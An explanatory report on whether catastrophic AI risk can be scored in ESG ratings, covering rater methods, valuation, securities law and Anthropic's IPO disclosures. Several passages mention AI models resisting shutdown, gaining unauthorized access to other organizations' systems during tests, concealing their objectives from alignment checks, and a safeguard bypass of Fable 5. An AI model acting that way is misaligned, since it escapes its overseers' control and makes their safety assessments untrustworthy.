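# Is catastrophic AI risk financially material and measurable enough for ESG ratings?

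## How ESG ratings turn a risk into a score

An ESG rating is a score of how exposed a company is to environmental, social and governance risks and how well it manages them. Environmental risks include carbon emissions and water shortages, social risks include workplace accidents and leaks of customer data, and governance risks include weak boards and unreliable accounts. Specialist firms gather the information, much of it from companies' own reports, and sell the scores to investors. Two of the best known are MSCI, which also compiles stock indexes, and Morningstar Sustainalytics, which covered more than 16,000 companies as of June 2024 (Sustainalytics, *ESG Risk Ratings Frequently Asked Questions for Companies*, 2025).

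The buyers are mostly asset managers and pension funds, which use the scores when choosing investments. MSCI also uses its own ratings when building indexes. The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body, surveyed its investor members about these products for its report *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (2026). Those who replied manage an estimated $28 trillion, though not all of that money is invested according to the ratings.

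Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or similar large-scale harm, up to human extinction. For example, a terrorist group might use an AI system to design a pathogen, or a system might pursue goals its developers never intended and resist their attempts to shut it down. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, are closest to the risk, and rating firms have begun to score them. In June 2026, MSCI gave SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, its lowest grade, according to *SpaceX obtiene la calificación de responsabilidad corporativa más baja; esto significa* (Roush, 2026). Sustainalytics has rated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

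ESG specialists who write about AI usually focus on harms that are smaller and more familiar than catastrophe. The guide to the subject from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, lists job losses, greenhouse gas emissions, electronic waste, privacy breaches and biased decisions, but not catastrophe. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Reality*, by Felleca, Bird and Rojas of Sustainalytics (2026), links the AI boom to data centers' energy use and carbon emissions. Rating firms already have ways to score harms like these. Catastrophe is harder to fit into the ratings, partly because of what they are meant to measure.

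### Risk to the company and risk from the company

A risk is financially material if it could change a company's value or an investor's decision. Double materiality also covers the company's effects on society and the environment. If a factory pollutes a river, for example, the dead fish and sick villagers count under double materiality even if the owner loses no money, but they are financially material only to the extent that they lead to fines, lawsuits, lost customers or other costs to the owner.

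Both large rating firms say they apply the financial test. MSCI (2026) defines the issues it rates as ones that "may result in financial losses or benefits to the company". Sustainalytics' *Methodology Abstract ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) requires that an issue could substantially affect a company's economic value, and calls it material if including it in financial reports or leaving it out would probably influence investors. A grade from either firm is therefore an opinion about how well a company has protected its own value. Many people take a good grade to mean that the company behaves well, but neither firm claims this.

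Sustainalytics has since separated harm from financial risk more sharply. Until 2025 its analysts judged controversial events, such as spills and scandals, on both the harm done and the risk to the company. Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Rating Methodology Update* (2025) announced that from September 2025 only the potential effect on enterprise value, roughly what the whole business is worth, would count toward the rating. Events in the two mildest of its five severity categories would no longer affect the score. Under Sustainalytics' *ESG Controversies Research Methodology Update* (2025), analysts assess the harm separately, based on how serious it was, how far it spread, what anyone did to repair it and how large a part the company played.

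Under double materiality, a real chance that a company's AI product kills millions of people is enough to include that risk in the assessment, whereas under the test that MSCI and Sustainalytics use, someone must first show how the risk affects the company's value.

### A worked example from Sustainalytics

Sustainalytics publishes its calculation, with an example for one issue at one company. It starts with exposure, which is how much of a risk the company faces before its own precautions are counted. Analysts score each industry on each issue, from 2 for low exposure to 10 for high, and treat anything below 2 as immaterial. In the example, the industry scores 6.

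Analysts then adjust for the particular company, using a multiplier that Sustainalytics calls the issue beta. A multiplier of 1 means the company is as exposed as the average company in its industry. Analysts move it up or down based on the company's products, finances, past events, locations and governance. They can adjust it further by judgment if they write down their reasons. The company in the example has a multiplier of 1.35, so its exposure is 6 × 1.35 = 8.1 points.

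Next, Sustainalytics sets the share of the risk that a company could manage even in principle, which ranges from 30% to 100% depending on the issue and industry. It gives five reasons why part of a risk may be beyond management's control: the nature of the product, the limits of technology, human error, outside actors and the complexity of systems. All five could plausibly apply to advanced AI. In the example, 90% of the exposure is manageable, which comes to 7.3 points. The remaining 0.8 points stay in the score whatever the company does.

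Finally, analysts give the company a management score between 0 and 100 for its policies, programs, measured performance and record of controversies. A single indicator within that score can be quite simple. On environmental policy, a company gets 100 for a very strong policy, 50 for an adequate one and 0 if analysts find none. The company in the example has a weak overall score of 31.9%, which removes 31.9% of the 7.3 manageable points, or 2.3. That leaves 8.1 − 2.3 = 5.8 points of unmanaged risk. The whole procedure fits in one line:

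*unmanaged risk = industry exposure × company multiplier × (1 − manageable share × management score)*

For larger companies, Sustainalytics repeats this for every material issue and adds up the results. Corporate governance is always among the issues for a listed company, with an industry exposure of 7. Smaller companies go through a shortened version that scores the company as a whole. The total then falls into one of five categories:

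| Category | Points of unmanaged risk |
|---|---|
| Negligible | 0–9.99 |
| Low | 10–19.99 |
| Medium | 20–29.99 |
| High | 30–39.99 |
| Severe | 40 and above |

Sustainalytics's score has no upper limit, though 95% of companies score below 50. Sustainalytics intends a point to mean the same thing in every industry, so that an investor can compare a bank with an oil company. A point does not represent a probability or a sum of money, and Sustainalytics states that its categories do not imply any prediction about the size or timing of financial losses.

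### What happens to an extreme risk on this scale

Suppose Sustainalytics added catastrophic AI risk to its list of material issues and gave frontier AI companies the highest industry exposure, 10. The risk score of a company with an average multiplier and no precautions would rise by 10 points, the width of one category. If it already had 18 points from ordinary issues, it would move from Low to Medium, with the same 28 points as a company whose score came entirely from problems with water, staff turnover and data protection.

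The manageable share also limits how much a developer's precautions can change its score. If analysts decided that developers could control only 30% of the risk, the lowest share the method allows, perfect precautions would remove 3 of the 10 points, so the most careful and most reckless developers would be at most 3 points apart. Treating the risk as fully manageable would widen the gap to up to 10 points, but analysts would then have to assume that nothing structural prevents a company from removing the danger altogether, which many people who worry about advanced AI would dispute.

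The scale seems to compress extreme losses, though this is an inference from the published ranges and Sustainalytics does not say it. At equal odds, a disaster that wipes out a company is a hundred times worse for its owners than a fine worth 1% of its value, but the highest industry exposure is only five times the lowest. The category labels compress the top of the scale further, since 41 points and 90 points are both Severe.

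The company multiplier can raise exposure to one issue above 10 points, since Sustainalytics allows it to run as high as 10 in theory. A multiplier of 2 would turn the 10 points above into 20 and push a company up two categories. But the same document describes multipliers above 2 as extreme and very rare, and the later guidance for companies gives 2 as the maximum. Sustainalytics also applies a correction that keeps the average multiplier within each industry at 1. One frontier developer among ordinary software companies could therefore have a high multiplier, but the companies in an industry made up of frontier developers could not all have one. A danger they share would have to be counted in the industry score, which is capped at 10.

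Sustainalytics has another way to add a risk missing from its standard list, but only after an event has occurred. If the event is unusual for a company's business, such as a human rights scandal at a maker of heavy machinery, the issue becomes material for that company. If a shock hits many companies at once, analysts can add a systemic issue. They did this after Russia invaded Ukraine, looking at the share of each company's assets in Ukraine. In both cases, an event in the second most severe category adds 6 points of exposure and one in the most severe category adds 8, unless analysts adjust the figures.

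That timing is reasonable for a scandal or a regional war, where a company may suffer for years afterward and investors still have decisions to make. It is of little use for an irreversible catastrophe and no use for extinction. A smaller accident might trigger the extra points and serve as a warning, which is probably the most realistic way for such events to influence a score. Since the 2025 change, however, an accident can add points only if it threatens the company's value, so a frightening near miss that did its developer no financial harm might add none.

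Sustainalytics could still act earlier. It describes its exposure scores as forward-looking and reviews the issues for each industry every year. *ESG Risk Rating* lists the main updates for June 2024, which dealt with water, raw materials, cybersecurity, business ethics and corporate governance and included no new issue for AI. The 2025 revision changed the treatment of events and did not announce an AI issue either.

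### MSCI's comparison with peers

MSCI's letter grades rate a company relative to others in its industry. The seven grades, from best to worst, are AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) calls them "not absolute". A bank and an oil company that both get an A each do well among their own peers, but they may not carry equal risk.

Under the 2024 method, analysts chose between two and seven environmental and social issues for each company. They scored the company from 0 to 10 on each issue, with higher scores for better management relative to exposure. They then took a weighted average of these scores and a governance score, which carried at least a third of the weight. Finally, they rescaled that average against the range of scores in the company's industry and converted it to one of seven ratings, each covering an equal band of scores, from CCC (below 1.429)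 to AAA (above 8.571).

Rescaling can hide a risk that a whole industry shares. In a simplified example, the averages in an industry run from 3 to 7, so a company with a 5 is halfway along the range and gets a rescaled score of 5 and a BBB. If MSCI then finds a danger common to the whole industry and takes one point off every company's average, the range becomes 2 to 6. The company drops to 4 but is still halfway, so it keeps its rescaled score of 5 and its BBB. No other company's grade changes either, although the analysts now consider every company riskier. MSCI does reset these ranges from time to time. Its *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026) records a revision for software and services companies in March 2025.

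So a risk that all peers share does not necessarily make their ratings differ. Ratings can differ if some companies manage the risk much better than others, or if only a few companies in the peer group face it. A frontier AI developer might well stand out if MSCI compares it with makers of accounting software, but it would not stand out among a few rivals that build similar systems and take similar precautions.

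ESG raters commonly compare companies with their peers. Clarity AI's *ESG Rating Methodology* (2026) scores financially material risks from 1 to 100 relative to other companies in the same industry. ISS STOXX publishes a company's rank among its peers and a separate score that investors can compare across sectors, so a whole industry can score poorly on the second measure.

AI was not among the 33 issues in MSCI's 2024 method. The closest were privacy and data security, and product safety and quality. MSCI replaced that method with version 5.0 on March 23, 2026. The changes in MSCI's record include new ways of scoring emissions targets, controversies and supply chains, but no issue called AI governance. The slides MSCI (2026) used to introduce the new model to clients mention AI as a tool for processing data faster. Analysts could still consider AI safety under an existing heading such as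 product safety, or after a controversy.

A separate heading for catastrophe may be awkward to add to MSCI's ratings because of how MSCI selects its issues. Although the ratings concern risk to the company, the 2024 method picks the issues for each industry by looking at externalities, the costs a business imposes on others. MSCI's *ESG Industry Materiality Map* explains that an issue's weight depends on how much the industry contributes to the harm compared with other industries, and on how soon the harm may come. For health and safety, MSCI starts from death rates, such as 0.45 a year per 1,000 employees in underground coal mines and 0.13 in surface mines. Frontier AI companies would presumably rank above every other industry for their contribution to catastrophic AI risk, but there is no death rate for a catastrophe that has never happened.

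## Whether catastrophic AI risk affects a company's value

An investor could believe that advanced AI might kill everyone and still see no reason to include that chance in a company's ESG rating. The rating is supposed to help investors choose between companies, but extinction would make every investment worthless, so no choice of shares would offer any protection. A pension fund that sold its shares in a frontier AI company and bought a supermarket chain would be no better off. Many investors also expect to sell within a few years, perhaps before the danger arrives.

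### A valuation example

Some simple arithmetic shows how far this argument goes. A company that pays out the same amount every year forever is worth that amount divided by the discount rate, which is the yearly return investors require. If the company also faces a constant yearly chance of losing everything, investors can add that chance to the discount rate:

*value = cash flow / (discount rate + yearly chance of total loss)*

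With a cash flow of 8 and a discount rate of 8%, the results are as follows:

| Yearly chance of total loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 / 0.08 | 100 |
| 1%, common to all companies | 8 / 0.09 | 88.9 |
| 1% common to all, plus 2% for this company alone | 8 / 0.11 | 72.7 |

The common 1% lowers every company's value by the same proportion, so only the extra 2% lowers one company's value relative to the others. That 2% might come from a permanent government ban, or from a ruinous court judgment after an accident that the rest of the economy survives.

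The example assumes that cash flow never grows, that the chances never change, that shareholders recover nothing, and that investors want no extra return for bearing the danger. It also assumes continuous payments; with one payment a year, the two lower values would drop by another point or two. The assumption of no growth matters most. If a company's cash flow grows by 4% a year, the same 1% chance cuts its value from 200 to 160, a fall of 20% instead of 11%, because more of its value comes from cash flow in the distant future. A danger common to all companies can therefore reduce the value of fast-growing ones more, probably including AI developers. But that difference is due to growth, not to how carefully a company handles AI.

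A short horizon protects an investor from this risk less than it seems to. In the example without any danger, 68 of the 100 comes from payments more than five years away. An investor who sells after five years needs a buyer for those later payments, and if buyers start to fear a catastrophe, the price falls before any catastrophe happens.

The rest of the skeptical argument seems right about extinction, but it doesn't apply to smaller catastrophes. If terrorists used an AI model to kill 100,000 people, markets and courts would still be open afterward, and the model's developer would probably fare worse than a supermarket chain. The financial case for rating this risk therefore rests mostly on disasters short of extinction, and on how governments, courts, insurers and customers respond to the fear of one.

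### The legal tests of materiality

US law has its own standard of materiality, which the Supreme Court set out in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). A fact that a company left out is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have considered it important in deciding how to vote. The Court did not require proof that the shareholder would have voted differently.

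In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks, the Court applied the standard to buying and selling shares. The test is whether the fact would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available, as quoted by the law firm WilmerHale in *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases*. For an event that may never happen, the Court weighs how probable it is against how large it would be. In 2011 the Court also declined to set a statistical threshold, rejecting a drug manufacturer's argument that reports of harm from its product could be material only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk, as the law firm Proskauer explains.

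A small chance of an enormous loss can be material in law even if nobody has good statistics on it. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so as shareholders they would lose no more from extinction than from an ordinary bankruptcy. The number of deaths does not add to that loss, so materiality depends mostly on the probability. In the valuation example, a yearly chance of 1% is clearly important, while a chance of 0.01% lowers the company's value by only about a tenth of a percent. The news site State of AI wrote in *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) that lawyers could call a warning of human extinction "the most material risk factor ever filed" or dismiss it as a category error, since securities law assumes that the worst outcome is financial.

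These tests determine what a company must tell investors. The main objection to using them for ratings is that a fact can be important enough to disclose even if it applies equally to every company an investor might buy, and so doesn't help compare them.

### Investors who own a bit of everything

A universal owner is an investor, such as a large pension fund, whose holdings are so broad that its returns depend on the whole economy. It can't avoid an economy-wide risk by selling one company and buying another, so it has a financial reason to want that risk reduced.

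Suppose an AI developer makes up 1% of such a fund's portfolio and could halve the common danger in the example, from 1% a year to 0.5%, by giving up a tenth of its cash flow. Every other company's value would rise from 88.9 to 94.1. The fund would gain almost 6% across its holdings, at a cost of about 0.1% of the portfolio. An investor who owned only the developer would see its value fall from 88.9 to 84.7 and would vote against the plan.

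This is a good reason for a pension fund to care about catastrophic AI risk, but it does not make the risk material to the developer. In the example, the precaution helps the fund but lowers the developer's value, so a rating based on that value would penalize the precaution. One developer's restraint may also achieve little if its rivals carry on, and Anthropic seems to take that view of slowing down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the company's registration document as committing it to outside evaluators but leaving most other measures for pacing AI development until the whole industry adopts them.

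### Government orders and fines

The clearest case of a government disrupting a developer's business over feared misuse of AI came in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released its new flagship model, Fable 5, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

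The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. But Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), called the flaws minor and said that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and customers got the model back the next day.

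At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Roytburg, in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026), wrote that investors now had to ask whether that figure allowed for a government willing to switch off the main product overnight. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tried to estimate the effect. FutureSearch's central estimate of Anthropic's value three months after listing barely moved, but the low end of its range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. It also lowered the chance of a listing by late May 2027 from 88% to about 78%. After the government backed down, the low end recovered to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's judgments, but one would expect a short suspension to change the likely outcome little and make the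 bad case worse. In November Anthropic went public at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

Sustainalytics uses the suspension in *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026) to show investors how government intervention can affect a developer. The risk extends beyond Anthropic, since the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

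No catastrophe had happened, and Anthropic said it knew of no harm from the technique. The government acted because it feared what hostile users might do. The episode is strong evidence that such fear can get a flagship product pulled from the market within a day. It is weaker evidence that a model's actual danger costs investors money, because by Anthropic's account the order had little to do with how dangerous the model was.

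Fines are a much smaller threat. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), and Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. Three percent of those nine months' revenue is about $1 billion, less than a thousandth of what the company is worth. California's 2025 law on frontier AI explicitly addresses catastrophic risk but caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The European Commission's power to order a model off the market is likely to worry investors more than either fine.

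### Lawsuits

Most legal claims against AI companies so far concern ordinary harms. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright case, which was only about 0.1% of its value at listing. California has sued OpenAI over a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That incident was more closely related to AI safety than the copyright case was, but it fell far short of a catastrophe.

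A catastrophe could bring far larger claims against an AI developer, and the developer's past warnings might help the plaintiffs. Anthropic told investors in October that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as quoted by Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026).

However, a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $15 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $150 billion, but the expected loss to its shareholders is at most $15 billion. At least 90% of the expected harm therefore falls on victims or taxpayers, and a test of financial materiality leaves it out. The share left out grows with the size of the disaster.

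### Insurance

Companies normally insure against rare, ruinous losses. Anthropic warned in its October filing that any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The center notes that insurers lack the data on the frequency and size of AI losses that they need to set prices. It wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that strike many policyholders at once, modeled on the scheme that covers US nuclear accidents.

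Developers have trouble insuring more familiar risks as well. In October 2025, Semafor described a shortage of insurance for claims that included Anthropic's copyright settlement. OpenAI had been unable to buy as much insurance as its lawsuits might require, according to Econofact, and some AI companies considered setting aside investors' money instead. A shortage of insurance is therefore not good evidence that insurers expect a catastrophe, but it does mean shareholders would bear more of the loss from one, until the company went bankrupt.

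Insurers might also make developers more careful. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published an argument based on fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets only part of the benefit because the neighbors become safer too, while an insurer that covers most of the street also gains from the neighbors' safety. An insurer with many AI developers as clients would have a similar reason to demand precautions, as a universal owner does, but only if it were willing to cover catastrophes.

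### Customers, staff and other companies' accidents

Anthropic lost a large customer in 2026 because it refused to loosen its limits on how its models could be used. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using its technology. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Roytburg. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could make other customers delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. A small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, bring in much of Anthropic's revenue, so losing a few of them could seriously hurt the company.

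Precautions can also lose a company business in less dramatic ways. To catch misuse of Fable 5, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days, a policy that it admits "carries real costs for us with customers". The filter that ended the June suspension also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that holding back a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position. Financial materiality may therefore not favor the careful developer. If a precaution loses more in sales than it saves in expected losses, it makes the company worth less, even if it makes the world safer.

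The company has also lost staff over fear of catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". State of AI reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year, the same as the common danger in the valuation example. One resignation hardly changes the value of a company this large, but a developer that lost many of its best researchers over safety would have a problem its rivals might not share.

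A developer can also be harmed by another company's accident. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, as Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Such an incident would hurt AI developers as a group but have little effect on companies such as supermarkets. This risk matters to an investor deciding how much to put into AI, but much less to one choosing between developers. MSCI's letter grades would largely fail to reflect it because they compare companies with their peers.

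### What Anthropic told investors about extinction

Before first selling shares to the public, a company must file an S-1, a registration document that lists the risks to investors. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and 93 of the 335 pages are about risk, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. The risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to a chart accompanying Mills' *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

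Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company also said its own safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around them. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and warned that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned.

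In September, State of AI had predicted that Anthropic would present the risk of extinction as a risk of regulation, liability and reputational harm. The prediction was partly right. Anthropic named the danger to humanity, but most of the consequences it described to investors were for its own business. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

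These disclosures tell investors what could happen but don't estimate the loss. A risk factor need not say how likely an event is or what it would cost, and a company's lawyers have good reason to include remote dangers, since a clear warning helps the company if investors later sue. The same section covers shortages of computing power and opposition to data centers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but an analyst can't turn that into a share price without a yearly probability, a rough likelihood of smaller disasters, and the part of the damage that would fall on Anthropic.

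Chakravorti instead argues that Anthropic counted what AI could cost its shareholders but left out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He wants it to file a second document, a Public Risk Statement, and points out that it is a public benefit corporation, whose charter requires it to balance shareholders' interests with the public's. This is close to asking for double materiality. His own examples are ordinary harms from AI in general, such as a fraud algorithm in the Netherlands that flagged innocent people and a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on software. He thinks some of these harms will eventually cost shareholders money anyway, as customers find that AI saves them less than they expected once they pay someone to check its work. That may well be true of bad software, but a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company long before it had paid for the damage.

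## Whether the risk can be scored reliably

A score for a frontier AI company could estimate how likely the company is to cause a catastrophe, how good its precautions are, or how much money its owners stand to lose. A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The most careful developer may still be dangerous if nobody knows how to control the technology, and a reckless developer's owners may lose little money if most of the damage would fall on other people. Raters have tried to grade precautions and financial exposure, but nobody has a tested way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

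### No record to check a probability against

The usual way to judge a forecaster is to compare predictions with events. If it rains on about 70% of the days for which a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain, its forecasts are well calibrated. No AI catastrophe has happened, so forecasts of one can't be checked this way, and years without one are very weak evidence about the risk. A decade without a catastrophe would occur about 90% of the time if the true chance were 1% a year and 99% of the time if it were 0.1%, so it hardly helps to distinguish between these estimates, even though they differ tenfold. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

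Analysts could instead look for warning signs, such as tests of a model's alignment, meaning how closely its goals match what its developers intended. But Anthropic warns in its S-1 that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" because, as Nolan reported, its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The models also do a growing share of Anthropic's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

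Suppose one model in ten is misaligned, and a test catches 90% of the misaligned ones with no false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If models get better at hiding misalignment and the test catches only half, that chance rises to about 5%. The test report for a passing model would look the same in both cases, so a rater who relied on it would miss a nearly fivefold increase in risk.

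AI companies' own safety policies don't supply a reliable measure of catastrophic risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read twelve companies' published policies on catastrophic risk and found no probability or severity scores for the dangers they describe. All twelve also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their policies often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

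### Grades for precautions

Precautions are easier to observe. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas.

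| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The last column covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. It makes up a sixth of the overall score, the same as information sharing, where one of the ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. For readers mainly concerned with catastrophe, the results for the separate areas are probably more useful than the overall grade.

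Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. Firm commitments earn more than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

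The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best performer on every criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying practices already in use. But it would still fall well short of the standards of older dangerous industries, with just 39% for analyzing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

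### Conduct or documents

The SaferAI scores are designed to rate documents, so a company can earn credit for promising outside audits and then hire incompetent auditors. It can also break its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the usual summary of test results, despite committing in its policy to share them. Conversely, a company with strong precautions but a vague policy would score too low.

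Documents also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute has since urged Anthropic to reverse the new policy's retreat from earlier commitments to pause development.

The Safety Index comes closer to measuring conduct. Its evidence includes how models perform on safety tests and how companies respond to serious incidents and treat whistleblowers. But most of the evidence is public information that the companies control. The institute says it often can't tell poor safety from poor transparency, can't verify individual claims, and has to assume that official reports are true. For example, it can't assess how well a company protects its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

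The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely the seven experts agreed on Anthropic's C+. That is a serious gap in a score that depends so heavily on judgment. Both assessments put Anthropic first, but they are not fully independent, since the institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence when assessing safety policies.

The ESG rater Sustainalytics stopped collecting non-public information from companies for its risk ratings in July 2025, according to *Improving Transparency for Investors* (Ellis and Ciumau, 2025). This makes the ratings easier for outsiders to check. But an AI developer can no longer earn credit for security measures or unpublished test results that it shows analysts privately, and some of the best evidence about catastrophic risk may be too sensitive to publish.

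### Anthropic's High rating

In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, Sustainalytics rated the company's ESG risk High, the second-worst category. The main drivers were product governance, data privacy and cybersecurity, and business ethics, according to *Sustainalytics* (Lupu, 2026), an article published by the firm's parent company, Morningstar.

Lupu thinks business ethics may be the most important of these in the long term, mainly because of conflicts of interest. Anthropic has committed to spend $819 billion on computing power, nearly $500 billion of it involving suppliers with their own AI ambitions, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Some of Anthropic's competitors are also its investors.

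Product governance is closest to catastrophic risk. It covers harmful outputs, misuse and the consequences of increasingly autonomous systems. Lupu credits Anthropic with a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, a board committee on safety and risk, and certification under an international standard for managing AI. But she also mentions continuing misuse across the industry and a US Federal Trade Commission investigation of Anthropic that began in September.

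Lupu also describes a gap between the risks Anthropic faces and what it discloses about managing them. The gap is in business ethics, including conflicts of interest, intellectual property and compliance. Anthropic publishes no comprehensive ESG report, but it does disclose a meaningful amount about safety, privacy and cybersecurity. It could therefore improve its rating by publishing better policies on conflicts of interest, even though those policies would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

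Catastrophic risk is mixed in with everyday product problems such as biased or misleading answers, so nobody can tell how many of Anthropic's points come from it. The share is probably small, judging by the drivers Lupu describes. Morningstar's journalists gave the subject more prominence. In *Anthropic's S-1*, Hawthorne (2026) highlighted three sets of warnings from the company's filing, starting with "P(Doom)", a common name for the probability that AI destroys humanity.

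The company with the best safety grade also has a High risk rating. These results are compatible because the Safety Index grades precautions, whereas Sustainalytics estimates the financial risk left after precautions. Lupu writes that AI companies have far more complex risks than traditional software companies, so a developer can be more careful than its rivals and still rate badly. Under Sustainalytics' formula, a hypothetical developer with 60 points of exposure, 80% of it manageable, and a management score of 50% would have 36 points of unmanaged risk, which is High. A rival that differed only in having a management score of 10% would have about 55, which is Severe. An investor who saw only the High rating might wrongly conclude that the first company was careless.

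In a separate report, Sustainalytics looks at AI safety more directly, comparing Anthropic and OpenAI on six aspects of trustworthy AI, one of which is risk and safety. In *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?*, Caldecott (2026) presents an analysis for investors, written with Jakob Thomä, of whether Anthropic brings society closer to thresholds beyond which AI's contribution to instability outweighs its benefits. One danger they consider is AI agents acting beyond oversight. Their analysis is about harm to society, so it is closer to double materiality than to an ordinary ESG rating.

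### SpaceX's CCC

MSCI gave SpaceX an ESG rating of CCC on June 11, 2026, the day before the company's $75 billion share sale. *SpaceX's rock bottom ESG rating reignites debate over sustainability scores*, published by Eco-Business, reports a governance score of 3.2 out of 10 and a controversies score of 1 out of 10, with a flag for one or more severe ongoing controversies. The governance concerns were about a share structure that gives Elon Musk outsized voting power and rules that make it hard for investors to challenge management. *Expanding ESG Transparency in Private Markets*, a Sustainalytics report (Bird, Vediakova and Stafford, 2026), also includes SpaceX as a case study.

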